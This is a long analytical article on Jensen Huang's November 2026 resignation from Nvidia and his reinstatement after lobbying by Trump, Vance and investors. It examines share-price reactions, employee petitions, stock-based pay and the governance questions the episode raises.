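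The share price moves on 9 and 23 November are easier to interpret. On 9 November, the first trading day after Huang's admission, Nvidia's shares sank while the Dow gained 1,104 points, according to Kiplinger's *Dow Adds 1,104 Points Even as Nvidia Stock Sinks*. The market's direction can't explain that fall, and the abnormal return must have been worse than the raw return. On 23 November, the price jumped within about two hours of the announcement, so minute-by-minute prices from that morning would give a much better estimate of the announcement's effect than closing prices.

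### Was Huang himself worth $950 billion?

Nvidia had the same chips, orders and engineers on Monday 23 November as on the Friday before. In 财联社's report, Joe Tigay of Equity Armor Investments said Nvidia's earnings and near-term prospects would be the same with or without Huang, but he thought it was a very different investment with Huang in charge. David Russell of the brokerage TradeStation thought that so much market value had never before depended on one executive. In The Straits Times, Thomas Martin of Globalt Investments called Huang "uniquely important to Nvidia and to the AI trade".

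The simplest explanation for the jump is that investors put a price on key-person risk, the risk of a company losing someone it depends on. The gain was about 24% of Nvidia's market value at Monday's close, which seems like a lot for one man who would have retired eventually. Mark Hackett, chief market strategist at Nationwide, didn't believe that explanation. "These are trillions of dollars moving on emotion, not fundamentals," he said in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Soars 1,471 Points as Huang Returns to Nvidia*.

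Hackett may be right, but a share price can change a lot without an equally large change in expected profits. A standard formula values a company at next year's cash payout divided by (r − g), where r is the yearly return investors demand and g is the growth rate they expect. If r − g is 4%, the company is worth 25 times the payout. If investors demand a slightly higher return or expect slightly slower growth, and the gap widens to 5.26%, the company is worth only 19 times the payout, a fall of 24%. Reversing that change raises the value by 31.5%. Investors could cause price moves of this size if they believed that, without its founder, Nvidia would grow one percentage point a year more slowly and be slightly riskier.

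It is harder to explain why the shares fell only 4.3% on the day Huang left but rose 31.5% when he returned. This is partly because the scandal had already pushed the price down before he resigned. The shares also fell by as much as 14% when the market opened on 12 November and then recovered most of that, so investors seem to have decided during the day that Nvidia would manage. They could still hope for a strong successor or a quick return. The chair's statement on 17 November made a quick return look less likely, and no successor had appeared by the end of the week.

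If Huang is simply very good at running Nvidia, its competitors' shares should rise when he leaves and fall when he returns. On 12 November AMD, which makes competing AI chips, rose 5.9%, and Broadcom, which designs custom chips for other companies, rose 5.5%. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital, told Xinhua that day that "this AI revolution is way bigger than that" and that customers would switch if someone else's chips became better.

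On 23 November both companies rose again, AMD by 6.9% and Broadcom by 3.0%, but they lagged well behind an index of chip companies, which gained 14%. The rises alone would count against this reading, but together with the lag they fit a mixed explanation, in which Huang's return was good for AI companies generally and slightly bad for Nvidia's competitors. Evidence of his ability from the business itself, such as late products, lost orders or departing engineers, would have taken longer than eleven days to appear.

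### The companies that depend on Nvidia's money

Huang also mattered to investors as the AI industry's financier and chief promoter. Nvidia invests in companies that buy its chips or build data centres around them. Its investment gives these companies cash and makes lenders more willing to lend to them, and they spend much of the money on Nvidia's chips. While this works, Nvidia and its partners all grow faster. But if Nvidia stopped investing, its partners would lose a source of capital and find it harder to borrow, and Nvidia would lose sales. A new chief executive might well be more sceptical of those investments than Huang, who made them.

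Nolan reported that some investors feared this. David Miller of Catalyst Funds thought the market's reaction showed "just how critical Huang is to investor confidence". Dan Ives, an analyst and longtime enthusiast for technology shares, told Fortune that the board had no choice and that the American technology sector needed the move.

The share prices give this account some support. Shares in CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips and rents out access to them, fell after Huang's exit and rose 22.3% on his return. Dell, which builds servers with Nvidia's chips, gained more than 20%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, depends much less on Nvidia and rose 6.3%.

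However, CoreWeave's shares probably swing more than Alphabet's on any day with big AI news, so the comparison needs the same β adjustment as an event study. Oracle also announced that day that it had all the funding it needed for its computing deal with OpenAI, which may explain part of its 12.3% gain. Lending terms would be better evidence than share prices. If lenders had demanded much higher interest from Nvidia's partners after 12 November and lowered it after 23 November, that would be hard to explain by anything except financing. By 2 December, lenders had offered CoreWeave more than it needed for a $4.3 billion loan, and the deal closed early, according to 财联社's *美股收盘：三大指数涨跌不一 道指豪取七连涨 英伟达跌3%* (2026). That shows credit was available after Huang's return, but not that it was unavailable while he was gone.

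### Political protection and the fear of more revelations

On 23 November, investors learned that Huang was back and that the president of the United States had personally wanted him back. Nvidia's sales to China depend on export licences, and its legal troubles depend on prosecutors and regulators, so the president's support could be worth a lot of money even to investors who thought Huang was replaceable. Tangermann (2026), in *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting and Chastised Them*, saw the president's intervention as one of the clearest signs yet that the government backs Nvidia's efforts to sell chips to China.

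The trouble with this reading is that Trump's support was no secret. He had publicly defended Huang on 31 October, and the shares went on falling for three weeks. What was new was that the support had worked, and that senior officials had told the board Huang was not a security risk. (Trump also said that the fall in the shares had made the directors easier to persuade, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *How Trump, Vance and a ‘war room’ brought Jensen Huang back*.)

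Investors react when the political danger seems to grow. Nvidia fell more than 3% on 2 December, after lawmakers said Huang's explanations had not convinced them, and again on the day of his Senate hearing. In Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026), Ellerbroek said investors had decided to "give Jensen a pass, but lawmakers and regulators have not". He thought the market was struggling to judge how much Congress's anger mattered. The best test would be a day when the government changed export policy but there was no news about Huang. If AMD, which sells under the same rules, then moved as much as Nvidia, the protection would belong to the industry rather than to Huang.

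Investors may also have been afraid of what they didn't know. Nvidia gave no reason for Huang's resignation, so an outsider could reasonably suspect that the directors had found something worse than an affair, such as leaked secrets or knowledge of smuggling. That suspicion became less plausible when the same directors voted unanimously to take him back, though the inquiry was unfinished and the directors could be wrong. Glen Smith of GDS Wealth Management said the decision removed "a key level of uncertainty from the AI trade". Luke Lango, a technology analyst, made a similar argument about the calmer days that followed. He said in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) that "sellers are running out of ammunition" when bad headlines stop producing new lows.

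Option prices could help separate fear of revelations from the other explanations. An option is the right to buy or sell a share at a set price, and it costs more when traders expect big swings. The VIX, which measures expected swings in the S&P 500 from option prices, fell nearly 26% on 23 November, but it reflects fear about the whole market. If traders feared Nvidia's secrets, the expected swings in its shares should have risen much more than those in AMD's after 12 November and fallen much more when Huang returned.

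### The AI bubble

The remaining explanation is that AI shares were in a bubble, and Huang's troubles gave people a reason to sell. In a bubble, buyers push prices above what future profits could justify because they expect to resell at a higher price, so almost any bad news can start a fall. This explanation fits the timing of the decline best, since nearly half of the fall in Nvidia's share price came before Huang admitted anything.

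But Nvidia's own shares don't look much like a bubble relative to its sales. They closed at $186.60 on 17 November 2025 and at about $125 a year later, while quarterly revenue more than doubled, so investors were paying about a third as much for each dollar of revenue. The more serious worry is that Nvidia's customers are borrowing huge sums to buy chips and may not earn enough from AI to repay them. If they can't, Nvidia's revenue will prove temporary, so a low share price relative to that revenue doesn't rule out a bubble.

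Analysts disagreed about how likely that was. Ajay Rajadhyaksha and Amrut Nashikkar of Barclays thought the risks would make data-centre construction "slower and more selective rather than derail it". They pointed to strong earnings, and S&P 500 companies were on course for earnings per share nearly 33% higher than a year before. Jonathan Krinsky of the investment bank BTIG was less optimistic and thought the S&P 500 might bounce to between 7,250 and 7,350 and then fall again. The index's moves in early December didn't settle the disagreement. It reached 7,404 on 1 December and was back at 7,297 three days later.

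The bubble account does not easily explain the rebound. Nothing investors learned on 23 November made AI customers more profitable or reduced their debts, yet shares rose sharply across the whole industry. Those who believe in the bubble can answer, as Hackett did, that nervous markets overreact in both directions.

Some of the buying also came from short sellers cutting their losses. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back for less, and they were on course to lose more than $12 billion that morning, according to MarketWatch's *Short sellers get smoked as Nvidia tallies biggest one-day gain* (2026). A loss of that size implies bets of about $35 billion, well above the $20 billion or so of Nvidia's shares traded on an average day. Short sellers who closed their bets had to buy shares, which pushed the price higher.

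Leveraged funds, which promise a multiple of a share's daily move, also added to the jump. A fund that promises minus two times Nvidia's return bets $200 against the shares for every $100 of investors' money. After a 30% rise it has lost $60 and has $40 left, but its bet has grown to $260. It has to buy $180 of shares to bring the bet down to $80, twice the money it has left. Leveraged funds that bet on a rise have to buy too, because their assets have grown. If this kind of buying explained much of the jump, the price should have slipped back over the following days. Nvidia did give up some of its gains early on 24 November, but rose on 30 November and again on 1 December.

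On Friday 4 December Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% after the news site Semafor reported that the company was expected to miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly report with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. That left them at least 7% below their close on 27 November. A late filing would worry anyone who feared hidden problems. But Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) also relayed reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had been stuck at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its target. AMD, Broadcom and CoreWeave fell sharply too, though they had no late filings. When Nvidia does file, clean accounts should help its shares recover relative to theirs if investors feared problems at Nvidia, but won't help much if the worry is that AI companies can't pay for all these chips.

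## How did Nvidia's employees react?

Thousands of Nvidia's employees appear to have wanted Huang back, and very few objected in public. By 20 November, a petition for his return listed about 10,000 signatories as current staff, which would be roughly a quarter of the company. But nobody is known to have verified the signatures, and employees who opposed his return had good reasons to keep quiet.

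### The petition and the internal messages

Before Huang resigned, a longtime engineer made the first appeal to the board. The engineer wrote in Nvidia's internal "suggestion box" that the directors should consider employees' feelings before acting, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Employees Petition For Jensen Huang's Return* (2026). The engineer wanted the board to share its investigation's findings with employees and formally ask them whether Huang should continue.

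The post had drawn more than 1,600 comments by 13 November. WIRED reported that several asked the board to find a way to bring Huang back, but it didn't say how many commenters supported him. "If you believe in the mission, bring back THE boss," one anonymous commenter wrote. Another thought Huang had done enough good to deserve a second chance.

After the resignation, one employee emailed the whole company to demand an explanation and wrote "I stand by Jensen". About two dozen others supported him on LinkedIn within hours. WIRED looked for posts by Nvidia employees who backed the resignation and found none. All this is weak evidence of what staff thought, because two dozen people are less than 0.1% of the workforce, and managers and future employers can read LinkedIn posts.

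The largest show of support was an online petition called Stand with Jensen, which argued that the board might have forced Huang out without due process. Anyone could sign it, and most of the signatories didn't work at Nvidia. Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026) reported more than 150,000 signatures on 15 November, including more than 7,500 that the campaign attributed to current employees. CBS News' *Petition to bring back Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO draws thousands* put the totals a day later at over 170,000 and almost 9,000. Hindustan Times' *Colette Kress's leadership under strain as 10,000 ‘employees’ seek Jensen Huang's return* (2026) gave the figure of 10,000 but put the word "employees" in quotation marks.

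The petition's count of employee signatures may be inaccurate. Evertiq wrote that the signatures could not be verified, and Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk signs petition to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* noted that nobody seemed to be checking them. So many outsiders signed that the count would be distorted if even a small share of them falsely claimed to work at Nvidia. If 3% had done so, they would have accounted for about 5,000 of the nearly 9,000 signatures attributed to employees on 16 November.

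Nvidia's annual report counted about 36,000 employees in January 2025, and the company has grown since. If it had 40,000 by November 2026 and all 10,000 signatures were genuine, a quarter of its employees signed the petition. The rest may have opposed Huang's return, agreed with the petition but not bothered to sign, or never seen it. Support among staff could therefore have been anywhere from 25% to nearly 100%.

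One employee told WIRED that support for Huang's return seemed widespread, and The Information later reported that thousands of staff wanted him back. Both could easily be right, but no independent survey of Nvidia's staff seems to have been published. A secret survey of 1,000 randomly chosen employees would have measured support to within about three percentage points. There is also no public sign that the board asked employees for their views, as the suggestion-box post had proposed.

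### What the company told staff, and who threatened to leave

Employees received two emails about the change of leadership, both reproduced in Kanchwala's *An Extraordinarily Difficult Period*. In the first, Harvey Jones, the new chair, paid tribute to Huang's work and said the board had full confidence in Kress.

Kress then thanked employees for their resilience and professionalism and called them Nvidia's "greatest strength". She acknowledged "an extraordinarily difficult period", promised to tell them more about the company's future within days, and called a company meeting for the morning of 18 November. Neither email mentioned the allegations.

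The lack of an explanation bothered even some employees who might have accepted Huang's departure. WIRED reported that many employees had expected the board to finish its investigation before making any big changes, but Huang left when it had barely begun. Darrel Dai, a robotics engineer, announced on X that he was leaving Nvidia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia engineer leaves company over lack of transparency around Jensen Huang’s exit*, Dai admired Huang's willingness to invest in robotics early and wanted to know exactly why Huang had resigned.

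The Wall Street Journal reported that Nader Khalil, a director at Nvidia who works on technology for developers, had sent a letter to the board and to the roughly 60 people who had reported directly to Huang. Khalil warned that irreplaceable people were thinking of leaving. The Journal's report, carried in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia Board Warned of ‘Irreplaceable’ Talent Loss in Employee Letter* (2026), described the letter as an escalation of the internal push to reinstate Huang. Khalil also argued that Huang's relationships around the world were a strategic advantage for Nvidia and that his leadership was critical to American dominance in AI, according to Kommersant's *Директор Nvidia Халил* (2026), a Russian summary of the Journal's report.

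The letter may have worried the directors, since chip design depends on engineers who have spent years on the same products. But there was no evidence of mass departures by 18 November, according to ifeng's *英伟达技术总监致信董事会* (2026), a Chinese report on the letter. Kress said on the earnings call that Nvidia's next products were on schedule, including Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and the Feynman generation of GPUs in 2028.

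Engineers who want to leave usually look for another job first, so Huang's eleven-day absence was too short to test Khalil's warning. A few departures would not have confirmed it either, since even with normal turnover of only 3% a year, more than 30 people would have left Nvidia in those eleven days. There seem to be no reports of special stock grants or other measures to keep staff.

A more dramatic threat, that Nvidia engineers would quit for Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, was apparently fake. Mark (2026) says in the blog post *The Nvidia engineers’ threat to quit for SpaceX is fake* that someone had taken the 2023 OpenAI staff letter and changed the names.

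### Huang's apology and the code of conduct

Huang apologised to staff three times, and what he apologised for changed. In his email of 8 November, which Nvidia published, he told colleagues "you deserve better from me", but presented his infidelity as a failure towards his family and a breach of trust. He did not mention the company's code of conduct. The Irish Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang apologises to staff* (2026) notes that news reports then alleged he had been in relationships with two Nvidia employees.

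On 23 November, the day Nvidia announced his return, Huang spoke to employees in the lobby of its headquarters in Santa Clara, California. *Woman hugs Jensen Huang in emotional return to Nvidia* (Stevenson, 2026) describes a video in which he says he is "terribly sorry" for what he has put them through, and an employee walks across the room to hug him while others cheer. He told them, "I'm going to be a better CEO the second time around."

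The next day Huang held a meeting for the whole company. According to *TRANSCRIPT* (Kabas, 2026), which is based on audio of the meeting, he asked for applause for Kress and then said that he had violated the code of conduct, parts of which he wrote himself. He called the violation unacceptable and said he had resigned because of it. "I would have asked that of you," he added. This was a fuller explanation than the company had given when he left.

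Huang then had to explain why he was back. He said that a breach of the code is never acceptable, but that "the facts and circumstances are always going to be evaluated", for ordinary employees as well as for him. Kommersant's *CNN* (2026) relays an account from CNN's sources at the meeting, who said he told staff that such mistakes don't automatically lead to dismissal.

This is reasonable in principle. Most companies consider how serious a breach was, whether the person admitted it and whether it harmed anyone. But an ordinary manager who resigned over the same breach would be unlikely to get the job back within two weeks, before the company had finished its investigation. Few managers could offer their employer a rise in market value like the one that came with Huang's return. If the "circumstances" include how much an employee is worth to the company, the code is stricter for people who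 are easier to replace.

The best check on Huang's claim would be Nvidia's past decisions about managers who had relationships with subordinates. His treatment would look consistent if the company had usually let them stay after a review, but staff could fairly call it favouritism if it had usually dismissed them. There are no public figures on these decisions.

### The employees who objected

Tom's Hardware reported on 15 November that not everyone at Nvidia supported Huang's return. The critics are much harder to count than the supporters because they had no petition. Criticising him by name was also risky, since his allies were campaigning to bring him back and his critics might soon be working for him again.

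Even employees who had no view on the espionage allegations had plenty to object to. A manager in a relationship with a subordinate can influence that person's pay, promotion and assignments. The subordinate may find it hard to refuse or to end the relationship, and colleagues may suspect favouritism even where there is none. Companies usually have someone else make decisions about the subordinate, but that doesn't work well for a chief executive, because every other manager answers to him.

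Some people may also have been glad to see him go because of how he treated staff. Nolan wrote that reports of Huang's "belligerent management style" had emerged during the scandal, though her article gave no examples. In a 2024 interview with the CBS programme 60 Minutes, Huang agreed that he was demanding and hard to work for, and said that extraordinary work shouldn't be easy. Some employees probably saw the same behaviour as the reason for Nvidia's success. Those who found it intolerable were more likely to have left already, so a petition of current staff would not include them.

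Employees who were angry about the reinstatement could stay at their desks, or attend the company meeting and say nothing. The cheering in the lobby and the applause at the meeting are therefore weak evidence of how many people objected.

### How stock-based pay affected staff opinion

Employees also had money at stake. Like most large American technology companies, Nvidia pays its staff partly in restricted stock units. Each unit is a promise of one share on a set date, when the unit "vests". An employee who leaves before that date normally loses the unit. The company usually sets the number of units when it grants them, so their value rises and falls with the share price.

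Take an engineer who received a grant worth $200,000 in mid-November 2025, when the shares cost $186.60. That comes to 1,072 units. If they vest in 16 equal quarterly portions over four years, the engineer gets 67 shares a quarter. A year later 268 units have vested and 804 have not. Before tax, the unvested units were worth:

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of 804 unvested units |
|---|---|---|
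| 6 November, before Huang admitted the affair | $186.64 | $150,100 |
| 13 November, the day after he resigned | $162.85 | $130,900 |
| 20 November, before he returned | ≈$125 | ≈$100,500 |
| 23 November, the day of his return | ≈$165 | ≈$132,700 |

The engineer lost about $50,000 on paper in two weeks and got back about $32,000 in one day. Longer-serving employees could have had much more at stake. In early 2023 the shares cost about $20, adjusted for a later stock split, so the same $200,000 would have bought 10,000 units. Someone who had kept 5,000 of those shares after they vested would have gained about $200,000 on the day Huang returned.

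Stock pay also makes Khalil's warning more plausible. A competitor hiring the engineer would usually have to make up for the forfeited units, which would have cost about $150,000 on 6 November but only $100,500 on 20 November. The fall in the share price therefore made Nvidia's staff cheaper to poach. Huang's return raised that cost again, regardless of what staff thought of him.

However, money probably wasn't the main reason employees signed the petition. Almost 9,000 had reportedly done so by 16 November, when the engineer in the example had lost about $19,000. Over the next four days the loss grew to about $50,000, but employee signatures rose only to about 10,000. If financial losses were the main motive, more employees should have signed as the losses grew, although perhaps most of those willing to sign had already done so. The suggestion-box post also came before the resignation, and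 its author asked for a fair process and a say in the decision.

Stock pay may have had a stronger effect on the employees who said nothing. An employee might have thought Huang had broken a rule that would have gotten anyone else fired, but still seen that his return would be worth tens of thousands of dollars to them and to most of their coworkers.

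## How did Trump, Vance and Huang's allies press for his return?

Huang's allies began lobbying within hours of his resignation on 12 November, and Trump and Vance joined them about a week later. Trump has been open about his part, telling CNBC on 23 November, "The board decided to do what we wanted to do" (quoted in The Business Times, *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers*, 2026).

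Much of the detail about who called whom comes from people whom reporters did not name:

| Date in November | Step in the campaign | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Allies start lobbying for Huang | Unnamed sources |
| About 16 | Trump says he "would not mind" if Nvidia took Huang back | On the record |
| 17 | Nvidia's chair says the board does not intend to | On the record |
| About 20 | Trump decides to help Huang | Unnamed sources |
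| 21–22 | Vance speaks privately to Huang | Unnamed sources |
| 21–22 | Vance telephones the board | A congressman, recounting Huang's testimony |
| 22 | Trump posts that he hopes the board will rehire Huang | On the record |
| 22, evening | Trump dials into the board meeting | Unnamed sources; accounts of what Trump has said differ |
| 23 | Trump says that he "convinced" the directors | On the record |

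### The lobbying group

According to Stanciuc, the Financial Times identified several of the lobbyists, including Uber founder Travis Kalanick, Goldman Sachs executive John Underwood, and the investors Gavin Baker, Brad Gerstner and Marc Andreessen. One ally set up a 45-minute call between Huang and Vance. The participants kept Kress, the interim chief executive, out of the talks.

Vance was a natural person to approach because he had worked in venture capital before entering politics. His relationships in Silicon Valley helped the administration deal with the board's concerns, according to a source cited in *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026).

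Several members of the group had a financial interest in AI. Baker's investment firm, Atreides Management, and Gerstner's, Altimeter Capital, reported owning Nvidia shares in 2025. Andreessen's venture capital firm owns stakes in many AI start-ups, which find it harder to raise money when investors lose confidence in the industry. Goldman Sachs earns fees when technology companies borrow or sell shares. What Kalanick stood to gain is less clear.

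None of this shows how much any of them made from Huang's return. Large US investment managers must list their American shareholdings within 45 days of each quarter's end, so by mid-February 2027 the public should know what Baker's and Gerstner's firms owned on 31 December. Those lists won't show whether either firm bought or sold in the weeks Huang was away.

A financial interest doesn't make their case wrong. The Information's *How Trump Put Jensen Huang Back in Charge of Nvidia* reports that Nvidia's shareholders had clamoured for Huang's return for days. The directors work for the shareholders, but they also had to consider national security and the company's rules of conduct, to which an outside investor could give much less weight.

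Elon Musk signed the Stand with Jensen petition and, according to a Futurism headline, said he would hire Huang. Musk also had a business interest, since his AI company, xAI, trained its models on Nvidia's chips and Nvidia was one of its investors.

Huang was also asking for his job back. ABC News' *'I made the deal'* (2026) reports that he had offered to rejoin the company before the board ruled it out. But one source told Curi and colleagues that "the President was pushing harder than Jensen".

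### How Trump became involved

After Huang resigned, Trump first suggested Tim Cook as a successor. A few days later he said only that he "would not mind" a reinstatement and that Huang had "learned a big lesson", according to CBS News' *Trump says he "would not mind" if Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang*. He then left for China to meet its leader, Xi Jinping.

The New York Times reported that Trump decided late that week to do whatever he could for Huang, despite the concerns of his national security agencies. Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026) quotes the newspaper as reporting that Trump asked Vance to talk to Huang and work with the board.

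According to Stanciuc, Vance's task was to get the directors an assurance about national security and confirmation that Huang faced no criminal charges. Very few senior officials knew what Vance was doing. Representatives of Vance and Huang declined to comment to the newspaper.

Trump confirmed part of this account, telling the Times that he had consulted Todd Blanche, the attorney general, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, before he recommended Huang's return. He didn't want to back Huang and then "have somebody get indicted". The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *The Frantic White House Push to Get Jensen Huang Back* (2026), described what followed as "a frantic 48 hours" in which Trump, Vance and other officials passed Blanche's assurances on to directors.

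On Sunday 22 November, hours before the board met, Trump posted on his social network, Truth Social, that he hoped it would rehire Huang. "The Country needs Jensen's leadership at NVIDIA", he wrote, according to Gioino (2026), in *'Totally involved'*. He argued that the success of both the company and the American economy depended on it.

Curi and colleagues reported that Huang's opponents in the administration now risked a backlash from the president. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had called for a new chief executive from outside Nvidia and a "dramatic shakeup", but he softened his stance that same Sunday.

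The public account of Vance's call to the board comes from Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California who questioned Huang on 1 December. Khanna told CNN that, according to Huang, Vance had called the board "to assure them and convince them to reinstate Jensen". Lotz (2026) reported in *Huang told lawmakers Vance urged Nvidia board to reinstate him* that neither the White House nor Vance's office responded to questions about it.

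Khanna's account is plausible and fits the New York Times' report that Trump asked Vance to work with the board. But Huang was not a director that weekend, so unless he joined the call, he could only have heard about the call from someone else. Vance or a director would be a better witness.

### Did Trump join the board meeting?

Semafor reported, citing unnamed people, that Trump dialled into a board meeting that weekend to argue for Huang's return. Curi and colleagues wrote that Trump told CNBC he had called into the Sunday meeting. The title of a video on the page of CBS News' *Trump, tech leaders and investors cheer Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia* also attributes this claim to him.

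Other reporters described the CNBC interview more cautiously. Gioino wrote that Trump didn't say whether he had dialled in himself, only that he was "represented" at the meeting. According to Stanciuc, Trump would not say who had spoken for him. His clearest statement was "I spoke to them", which could mean that he addressed the whole board or that he called a few directors separately.

Trump almost certainly spoke to some directors, but the claim that he joined the meeting comes mainly from Semafor's sources. Whether he joined matters because a director would find it harder to argue against Huang's return with the president on the line. If he did join, the minutes should record it, and Delaware law, which governs Nvidia, lets stockholders with a proper purpose ask to see them.

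Trump and Huang's exchanges with each other may be much less well documented. When CNBC asked Trump when he had last spoken to Huang, he answered by talking about the board. Huang testified on 1 December that he usually went somewhere private when Trump called (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*). He said he routinely deleted text messages and could not recall whether he had deleted any exchanged with Trump.

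### Trump's reasons

Trump set out his case in a telephone interview with CNBC on the morning of 23 November. *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026) reproduces much of the transcript. He gave four main reasons:

- Huang is a genius, and the country doesn't have enough of them.
- A government investigation had found that Huang showed bad judgement but "did nothing wrong".
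- Losing Huang's "brain power" would be a bigger threat than anything in the allegations.
- Nvidia was suffering without him, and Nvidia is "a very important part of our country".

To support the first reason, Trump said Huang has "other chips in his brain that nobody else knows about". Huang may well have better ideas about future chips than anyone else at Nvidia, but thousands of engineers design the company's products, and Kress had told analysts six days earlier that the next two generations were on schedule.

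Trump didn't identify the investigation he mentioned, which makes it hard to assess. Several inquiries were still open, and ABC News asked the White House which one he meant. The assurance that officials gave the board has separate problems.

The security argument has merit, since a rival state would benefit if America's leading chip company declined. But Trump also played down the allegation. When the interviewer said that Alice Huang had reportedly been in contact with an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, Trump replied "who isn't in contact?" and pointed out that he had just met Xi. US officials allege secret reports to a spy agency about an American executive, which are very different from a president's official talks with a foreign leader.

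Trump added that he had spoken to Xi about Huang "at length", and that Xi called Huang brilliant but didn't really know him. This is strange evidence in Huang's favour, because the allegation is that China was trying to influence him.

CNBC also asked whether the previous week's sell-off had affected Trump's thinking. "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term," he said. The timing suggests the share price mattered more than he admitted. Huang was just as talented on 12 November, yet Trump's first response was to suggest a successor. Over the next eight days Nvidia lost about a quarter of its value. Trump also had more legal advice by then, which might explain some of the delay.

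Trump had political reasons to worry about the market. PBS News' *Why Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back on top* (2026) notes that he had staked the nation's economic growth on AI. A long slump in AI shares would have damaged his economic record as well as people's savings.

Trump had money at stake too. Gioino reported that Nvidia was one of Trump's three largest individual shareholdings at the end of 2025, worth between $12.5 million and $58 million. Trump bought up to $380,000 more a few weeks before the scandal. Nvidia shares worth $10 million on Friday 20 November gained about $3.2 million the following Monday.

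The White House says outside advisers manage Trump's investments without direction from him, and his disclosures contain no evidence against this. But even if he didn't choose to buy Nvidia shares, he could have known that he owned them.

Richard Painter, chief ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, raised two concerns about such holdings. A president or his appointees might favour policies that lift the shares, and someone might trade on government information that other investors don't have. Federal conflict-of-interest rules don't formally bind the president, but the government's ethics office has long advised presidents to act as if they did.

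### The arguments that Huang's allies made

The allies told Trump that Huang was "too big to fail", sources told Curi and colleagues. The phrase comes from banking, where it describes a bank whose collapse would bring down so many others that the government feels compelled to rescue it.

Nvidia has some of this importance, because its shares weigh heavily on the stock market and its investments support other AI companies. But the emergency was a fall in share prices, not a risk that Nvidia would fail, and the company had just reported record revenue. After the 2008 crisis, regulators made large banks hold more capital and plan for their own collapse, so that they would not need rescuing again. The equivalent for Nvidia would be a succession plan, which it reportedly lacked. A chief executive has little reason to prepare a successor if he can keep his job because there isn't one.

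The allies also appealed to Trump's distrust of the intelligence agencies by portraying Huang as the victim of "deep state" officials who were leaking against him. Earlier in the year, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had circulated a memo to senior officials that included findings about Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. A Rubio ally said he was "mortified" when it leaked.

A leaker's motives don't show whether the information is false, though some officials may have wanted to damage Huang, particularly since Nvidia was lobbying for more sales to China at the time. A senior official who defended Huang accused people of "weaponizing some true information" and argued that the intelligence never established that Huang was compromised or had knowingly broken US law. That argument is a more serious defence than a complaint about leaks, but outsiders can't check it while the intelligence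 is secret.

A third reason concerned AI policy. Trump and Vance reportedly saw Huang as a champion of open models, which anyone can download and run. Customers can use closed models, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, only through the companies that control them. Open models can be cheaper and give users more control. They also benefit Nvidia, because more organisations then need their own chips.

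Anthropic had been warning the administration that Nvidia's advanced chips power Chinese open models that are catching up with American ones. This argument concerns Nvidia's sales policy, and a different chief executive could have supported open models too.

### Should a president choose a company's chief executive?

Nvidia's board chooses the chief executive, and the president has no general power to do so. He also has no duty to Nvidia's stockholders, who can vote against a director but can't hold the president to account for a bad appointment.

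Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, told The Business Times that the campaign was "very much of a piece" with the administration's habit of interfering in corporate management. Jeffrey Gordon of Columbia University calls the wider approach "Presidentialism". It is most visible when a powerful chief executive becomes close to Trump and so escapes the board's control.

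Gordon's point also applies beyond November. Directors supervise a chief executive partly through the threat of dismissal, but Nvidia's directors had just accepted Huang's resignation and then reversed themselves under pressure from the president. If they find another problem, both they and Huang will know that they might not be able to uphold a dismissal.

"President Trump was totally involved and this is a great decision," said Steven Cheung, the White House communications director, who repeated Trump's line about protecting geniuses. A source close to Vance told Curi and colleagues that keeping Huang was the best option for national security. Trump praised the directors for acting "really responsibly" and said he knew perhaps one of them.

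The administration's best defence is that the directors asked it a question only the government could answer. They had no access to the intelligence about Alice Huang, and Trump said they "did ask for assurance on the national security threat". A company that fears its chief executive is a security risk should be able to ask officials what they know. If Blanche and Clayton had answered in writing and left the directors to decide, few people could have objected to their involvement.

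By his own account, Trump campaigned for Huang's return. He posted publicly that the country needed Huang, spoke to directors "directly and indirectly", and said afterwards that he had "convinced" them. Asked whether Huang would have returned without him, he said, "I believe my intervention was very important." He may be exaggerating, as the directors also had to consider a falling share price and a failing search for a successor.

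This is hard to treat as ordinary advice because the government decides which chips Nvidia can sell to China, and its agencies were investigating possible smuggling. Trump had also bargained with Huang in person. Huang testified that Trump first wanted half the proceeds of H200 sales to China (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25%.

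When Trump contacted directors, he had already set the terms of Nvidia's access to a huge market. Nobody has publicly produced evidence that he or Vance threatened to change those terms, and they may not have needed to. Trump told CNBC that if another board had fought him, "it would have been a disaster, in my opinion". He may have meant for the share price, but a director could reasonably have worried about Nvidia's licences too.

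The Wall Street Journal called the campaign "unprecedented", and Basu (2026), in *Nvidia's one-man board*, placed it among the most extraordinary presidential interventions in corporate history. At least one earlier president's administration had decided who should run a large company. In March 2009 Rick Wagoner resigned as head of General Motors at the request of Barack Obama's administration. But General Motors was close to bankruptcy and had already borrowed $13.4 billion from the government, which could set conditions as a lender. Nvidia was highly profitable and needed no rescue.

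### The Intel precedent

The closest precedent is Trump's treatment of Intel, another American chipmaker, in August 2025. On 7 August he called its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, "highly conflicted" and demanded that he resign immediately. Tan had invested in many Chinese technology companies, and a senator had questioned whether some of them had ties to the Chinese military. Tan told Intel's employees that misinformation was circulating about him and that he had always met the highest legal and ethical standards.

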